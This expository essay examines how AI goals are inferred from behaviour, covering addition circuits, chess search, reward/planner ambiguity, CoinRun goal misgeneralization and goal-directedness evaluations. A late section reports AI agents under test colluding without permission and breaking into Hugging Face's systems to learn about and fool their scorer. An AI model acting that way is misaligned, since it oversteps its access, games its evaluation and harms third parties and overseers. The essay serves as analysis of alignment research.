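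The zero scores in *The Illusion of Thinking* are also from early 2025. In June 2026, METR's lowest rough estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours. METR's software tasks are very different from listing disk moves, and the model could use files and tools. Still, the older results are a poor guide to how much work a current model can do without a fatal mistake.

### How language models add

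A model's correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. For example, a model could add without carrying digits by using trigonometry, as *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) claims language models do. On a dial with 100 marks, 3.6 degrees apart, the number 27 is at 97.2 degrees and 64 is at 230.4 degrees. Adding the angles gives 327.6 degrees, which is the mark for 91. A network can do the same by storing the cosine and sine of each angle and combining them with the formula cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*.

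The dial gives the right answer whenever the sum is below 100, but for 68 + 57 the hand goes all the way round and stops at 25. By itself, the dial computes addition modulo 100, just as the 8-bit adder computes addition modulo 256. To answer 125, a model needs another part to register the extra hundred.

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025), which traces how information about a sum changes from layer to layer, cites this work alongside a paper whose title describes a different method, a "bag of heuristics". One heuristic might be that two numbers between 40 and 60 have a sum between 80 and 120. Another might be that an odd number plus an even number is odd. Combining enough rules like these can leave only one possible answer.

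The method taught in schools, a bag of heuristics, and a dial with a part for the hundreds could all give the same answers when adding two-digit numbers, but they would extend to longer numbers differently. The school method only needs to be repeated for each new column, as in the relay of adders. The heuristics need new rules, and the dial needs more marks or more dials. So to say what a model would do with longer numbers, given enough room, we have to know which method it uses.

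The methods also tend to produce different errors. If the hand is slightly off, 27 + 64 might come out as 90 or 92, while a model that doesn't carry will output 81. These errors are only clues to the method, because a model could use several at once. A researcher can test whether a model uses a method by changing or deleting the part that seems to implement it and seeing whether the expected errors appear. Llama 3.1 went on adding after Sutter and colleagues deleted its apparent "carry", which is evidence against the claim that it would carry through longer numbers as a schoolchild does.

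Internal evidence can also show that a model has an ability its answers seem to rule out. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) uses off-by-one addition. Suppose the prompt says that 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, and then asks for 3 + 3. If the model answers 7, it may have worked out 6 and added one, or it may have gone straight to 7. If switching off part of the network changes the answer to 6, and also removes the extra one from other sums, it is reasonable to conclude that the model adds normally first, and so that its answer of 7 is not evidence that it can't add.

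As with other attempts to find an algorithm in a network, researchers have to check that the mapping they use to interpret its activity doesn't do the arithmetic itself. They also have to check that the parts they found do the same job for longer numbers, because a model may use one method for two digits and another for ten. If they find a part that tracks the last two digits of the sum but none that tracks the hundreds, they can predict that the model will answer 25 to 68 + 57. Whether 25 is a mistake depends on whether the user wanted the whole sum or only its last two digits.

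## Does an AI system's behaviour fix what its goal is?

People ask what goals an AI system has, as well as what its users want from it, and they usually try to infer the system's goals from its behaviour. An old-fashioned chess program is a good first example because we know exactly how it chooses its moves.

Suppose a chess program looks six moves ahead. It scores the positions that could arise and makes the move that leads to the best score if both sides play as well as they can. The score is mostly a count of pieces, with one point for a pawn, three for a bishop and nine for a queen, and checkmate counts for more than all the pieces together. We could say that the program's goal is to win but that it doesn't look very far ahead, or that its goal is to get the best score six moves from now and that it is very good at this.

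Both descriptions fit every move. Suppose the program is about to lose a bishop but can delay the loss by giving up a pawn. It gives up the pawn, because six moves ahead it will then be one point down instead of three. A few moves later it gives up another pawn for the same reason, and it eventually loses the bishop anyway. Chess programmers call this the *horizon effect*. The program has made several mistakes if its goal is to win, but none if its goal is to have the best score six moves ahead.

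We might try to determine the program's goal by asking what it would do with more resources. If its goal is to win, a twelve-move search would reveal that the bishop is lost, and the program would keep its pawns. If its goal is the best score six moves ahead, a deeper search would not help, and it would go on giving pawns away.

Running the program on a faster processor won't help us decide which description is right, because the number six is part of the program, which would make the same moves sooner. If an engineer changes the six to a twelve, the program will keep its pawns, but someone can always say that she has given it a new goal. The larger versions of the 8-bit adder raised the same difficulty.

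Many chess programs search as far ahead as they can in the time available. On a faster processor, such a program searches further without anyone editing it, so we can't say its goal is the best score at exactly six moves. Deeper search can also distinguish between other goals. A program whose goal is to have more pieces, with no special score for checkmate, plays much like one whose goal is to win when neither searches far enough to reach the end of the game. With a deep enough search, the program whose goal is to win will sacrifice its queen to force checkmate ten moves later, while the one that only counts pieces will keep the queen.

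### Planners and rewards

The ambiguity is much worse if we know less about how a system chooses. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied how a machine might learn what people want by watching them. They call the complete rule for what someone does in each situation a *policy*, and divide it into a *reward function* and a *planner*. The reward function measures how good each action is in each situation. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, and includes all the person's skill, bias and short-sightedness. For the chess program, the reward function could be the score and the planner could be the six-move search.

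Their theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. So the chess program's goal might be to lose, or to keep its knights on white squares, if its planner is strange enough. Watching the program for longer doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy.

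The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest combination. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the planner and the reward function. They show that three absurd pairs do about as well as any pair can:

- The system wants nothing, and its planner produces the policy regardless.
- The system wants to do exactly what it does. Its reward is 1 for the action it takes and 0 for any other, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
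- The system wants to avoid doing exactly what it does, and its planner always picks the worst action.

We can get the policy from any planner and reward function that produce it by giving the reward function to the planner, which takes only a few extra instructions. So the description of such a pair can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Each of the absurd pairs can be built from the policy with only a few instructions, so its shortest description can't be much longer than that of the simplest pair.

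This assumes a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Somebody could invent a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest to write, just as Kripke's sceptic could invent one that makes a different function the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered measures that count running time as well as length, and found that the pair in which the system has no goal still scores well.

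"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" argues, but does not prove, that for a human being the sensible pair of goal and planning method is more complicated than the absurd ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of how a person acts already includes this effect, but a sensible pair must also settle how much of it is bias and how much is a taste for chocolate. People from different cultures, or the same person on different days, judge that differently.

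The chess program is an easier case. The shortest description of its moves is probably the program itself, which is a search and a way of scoring positions. If we say its goal is to make exactly the moves it makes, we still have to specify those moves, and the only short way is to include the search and the scoring. The absurd pairs may be almost as short as the sensible one, but only because they contain the same search and scoring.

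This doesn't help with a fourth pair, in which the goal is the lowest score and the planner always chooses the action that serves its goal worst. That description needs only two extra minus signs. As with reversing the voltage rule on every wire of the adder, no test of the program can tell the two readings apart. The choice between them matters when the reward function is used with a different planner, as it would have to be in a machine that helps people. If such a machine wrongly concluded that a clumsy chess player was trying to lose, it would help her lose.

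### Assumptions, new environments and looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to add *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A common one is that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. This rules out the player who wants to lose and always fails. But it treats mistakes as random, whereas the horizon effect produces systematic ones. An observer who saw the chess program give away pawns in game after game might conclude that giving away pawns is one of its goals. Other researchers assume particular kinds of weakness, such as short-sighted planning, and infer the weaknesses and the preferences together.

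People often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share some assumptions, since observation alone can't tell them how to divide behaviour into planner and reward. These assumptions need not be conventions in Lewis's sense. A castaway with nobody to agree with would probably make the same ones to work out whether a goat was looking for food or for shade.

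Another reply is to change the environment. A well-known example uses CoinRun, a game in which the player's character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. An agent trying to get the coin and an agent trying to get to the right-hand end would act the same way in these levels, so the training could not favour one goal over the other. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It still dealt with the obstacles, so it had not simply become bad at the game.

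The test is strong evidence against saying that the agent wants the coin. One could still say that the agent wants the coin but believes that coins are always on the right, which keeps the old reward function and changes the planner. Ruling this out requires an assumption about the planner, for example that the agent can recognise a coin in front of it. The test also doesn't show whether the agent wants to move right or to reach the end of the level, though testing it on levels that end on the left could.

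Amin and Singh studied agents that always act optimally. As Armstrong and Mindermann explain, an observer who sees such an agent in every possible kind of environment can identify its reward function, apart from changes of scale that don't affect its choices. The planner theorem still holds because it doesn't assume that the agent acts optimally. If the agent may have weaknesses of any kind, an observer can explain each new action by a new weakness.

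We can also look at how the system reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one possible hand would beat it. Bob is unlikely to have that hand, but he has been betting as if he does. Alice decides to stay in. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will. These opposite goals lead to the same action. If we could read her thoughts as a program, we could check whether her decision depends on the cards or on Bob's behaviour.

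That would settle the question only if we knew which part of the program stood for the cards and which for Bob's behaviour. We can't rely on variable names for this, and a neural network doesn't have any. Researchers would need a mapping, and they would face the same difficulties they had in deciding whether Llama 3.1 carries the one when it adds.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that we should judge a claim about a system's goal by how well it helps us predict what the system will do. We could predict a chess computer's moves from the physics of its circuits or from the design of its program, but either method would take far too long during a game. It is much quicker to assume that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and can see the board, and then work out what a sensible player would do. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*. On his view,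 a system has beliefs and goals if this method predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail.

The intentional stance applies trivially to anything. We can say that a lectern wants to stay where it is, but this tells us nothing new about what it will do. Attributing goals to the chess computer, by contrast, lets us make predictions we couldn't have made otherwise. Dennett didn't think goals were imaginary, because whether attributing them helps us predict a system depends on the system. He also accepted that two interpretations might work equally well, and denied that there must then be a deeper fact about which is correct.

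This gives us a reason to reject the absurd pairs. "It wants to do whatever it does" predicts nothing until we know what the system does. The intentional stance is less helpful for choosing between "it wants to win, and searches six moves ahead" and "it wants the best score six moves ahead", because both predict the same moves. A human opponent will find both useful, and may think about winning at the start of the game and about the six-move limit when setting a trap.

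MacDermott and colleagues (2024) turned Dennett's idea into a formal measure of *goal-directedness*. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that this measure depends on how well a proposed goal predicts a system's behaviour. Such a measure needs some limit on which goals people may propose, because otherwise a reward for doing whatever the system does would get a perfect score.

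### How hard do language models try?

A weak chess player who does her best may lose more often than a strong one who is bored. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore tried to separate how hard a model tries from how much it can do. They define its goal-directedness on a task as

(actual result − random result) ÷ (best result within its abilities − random result).

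A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of its abilities, even if they are poor, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

One task that Everitt and colleagues set was to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error of about a tenth of the height, so a careful builder would take several readings and average them. They also asked the model just to estimate the height of a single block, to find out how accurately it could measure.

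With four blocks, a random tower averages 15 centimetres and a perfect builder's averages 17. If a model measures single blocks well enough that its towers could average 16.8, but they average only 16.2, its score is (16.2 − 15) ÷ (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using tasks with three, four and five blocks. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest overall. Both also did very well on a task that involved planning and building two towers of similar height, although no model did it perfectly.

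One model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was also tested with different instructions. Its towers improved when it was told to "really go for it" and got worse when it was told that its answer didn't matter. But even with encouragement, it did not come close to what its measuring ability allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the main tasks, which suggests that the scores reflect something about the models and not just about one puzzle.

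All of these models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The method also assumes that the model's goal is the one in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and a model with that aim would have good reason to stop after one measurement. If we changed the reward to include a small penalty for each measurement, the same run might score close to 1. A low score therefore shows that the model isn't fully trying to build the tallest tower, but not whether it lacks effort or is pursuing something else.

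A low score could also mean that a model can measure and build but is bad at combining the two. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right plan. They also checked that longer conversations didn't explain the drop in accuracy. These checks make lack of effort a more plausible explanation, but the method still depends on assuming that small tasks reveal everything a model can do, which is the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann said observers would need.

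### A useless key

Arghal and colleagues tested the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, and also examined its internal activity. They gave it a text map of a maze and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The model chose the best step less often in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Reflecting or rotating the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. CoinRun's training levels did not vary in these ways, and an agent whose only goal was to go right would have failed these tests.

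The researchers then added a key that opened a door on the way to the goal, and the model fetched it and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs. Of the steps that weren't the best available, 75% went towards the key. In another maze, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67% of runs.

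We could say that the model wants keys a little, or that it wants only to reach the goal but half expects keys to be useful. Arghal and colleagues suggest something like a mixture, in which the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games and doesn't always suppress that association in favour of the task. We could test this further by repeating in the prompt that the key is useless. If the model then stopped pursuing it, a mistaken belief would be the better explanation. If it still took long detours to get the key, we would have more reason to say that getting keys is one of its goals.

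To find out how the model represented the maze, Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural network to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions were right for about three-quarters of the squares at best, and usually put the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, 58% of the model's wrong steps would have been right if the maze had matched the reconstructed map. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

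The 58% is less impressive than it sounds, because even a random map would make perhaps a quarter to a half of the wrong steps look right. There are only four possible steps, and one or two of them are usually best. The true map also fitted the model's steps better overall, at about 87% compared with 83% for the reconstruction. The reconstruction did better than the true map when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also makes it easier for a step to count as right.

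The experiments that changed the model's internal activity were also inconclusive. The researchers changed a single layer at the places where they had read off the map, and this had no effect. Changes affected the model's steps only when made in all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text, so it remains unclear whether the model uses the map. If we can't be sure what a system believes, it is harder to tell a mistake from an unexpected goal. Bellot and colleagues (2025) proved results that, according to Arghal and colleagues, strictly limit what a system's behaviour can reveal about its goals when its picture of the world is wrong.

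### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks communicated with one another without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who helped to investigate, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she at first thought the agents wanted to steal the answers to their tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to mainly want information about the program that would score their work, so that they could fool it.

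The break-in alone fits either motive. But the agents had already found a way to produce the correct answers, so an agent that wanted only those had little reason to break in. They went on because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, though OpenAI had not set up such a check. An observer who didn't know about this belief, and saw agents with correct answers looking for something else, might have concluded that they didn't want to pass.

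The investigators could also read the agents' written reasoning. They had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive for each:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared credentials or infrastructure | 66 |
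| Exploring in case something turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick a main motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% of them and finding solutions or records for about 30%. METR adds that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that nobody had time to check the classifications in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that took part in the attack, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

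Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. This counts against the idea that each agent wanted only a high score for itself, although several of these agents thought they had already lost their own chance. Many agents also had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help and just hoped to find something useful, so it may be wrong to look for a single precise motive in their case.

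The rival motives would lead to different behaviour. If agents wanted to satisfy the scorer, they should lose interest in it once they learned that only the answer counted. Researchers could test this with similar agents in a sealed environment, but they may never be able to test the agents that carried out the attack, because OpenAI has shut down the main model involved and restricted access to it.

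### When to call a system aligned

People usually call an AI system *aligned* if it pursues the goals that its developers or users intend. Some uncertainty about whether a system is aligned is just a lack of evidence. Before anyone moved the coin, nobody could tell which of two goals the CoinRun agent had, but there was already a fact about what it would do when the coin moved. Calling that agent aligned would have been a false prediction. More varied tests and a closer look at how the system works can reduce this kind of uncertainty, though the chance to run the right test may be gone, as with the Hugging Face agents.

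Other uncertainty about a system's goal depends on what someone wants to know. A person who buys the chess program that searches six moves ahead to play at home can treat that limit as a weakness or as part of the goal, and will see the same games either way. An engineer who plans to increase the search depth needs to know what the program will do then, so she has to choose which parts of it to keep fixed. The same applies to a company that plans to give a language model more time, tools or copies of itself. Calling the model "aligned" is then incomplete unless we say for which tasks and with which resources, much as calling a computer "Turing complete" is incomplete unless we say what may grow.

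Agreement among people matters mainly because of the word "intend". Developers, users and regulators may want different things from the same system, and someone has to decide whose wishes count, just as METR had to decide whether a run that cheats counts as a success. Whether people settle this by convention or by argument, they settle only the standard, not whether the system meets it. The CoinRun agent, for example, would still run past the coin even if everyone agreed that it wanted the coin.

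Some pairs of goals may also never be separated by any test, because they differ only in situations that never arise. It wouldn't matter which of the two we attributed to a system if we could be sure those situations would never arise, but people are often wrong about which situations will. In every level the CoinRun agent had seen in training, for example, the coin was on the right, so those levels gave no reason to expect it anywhere else.
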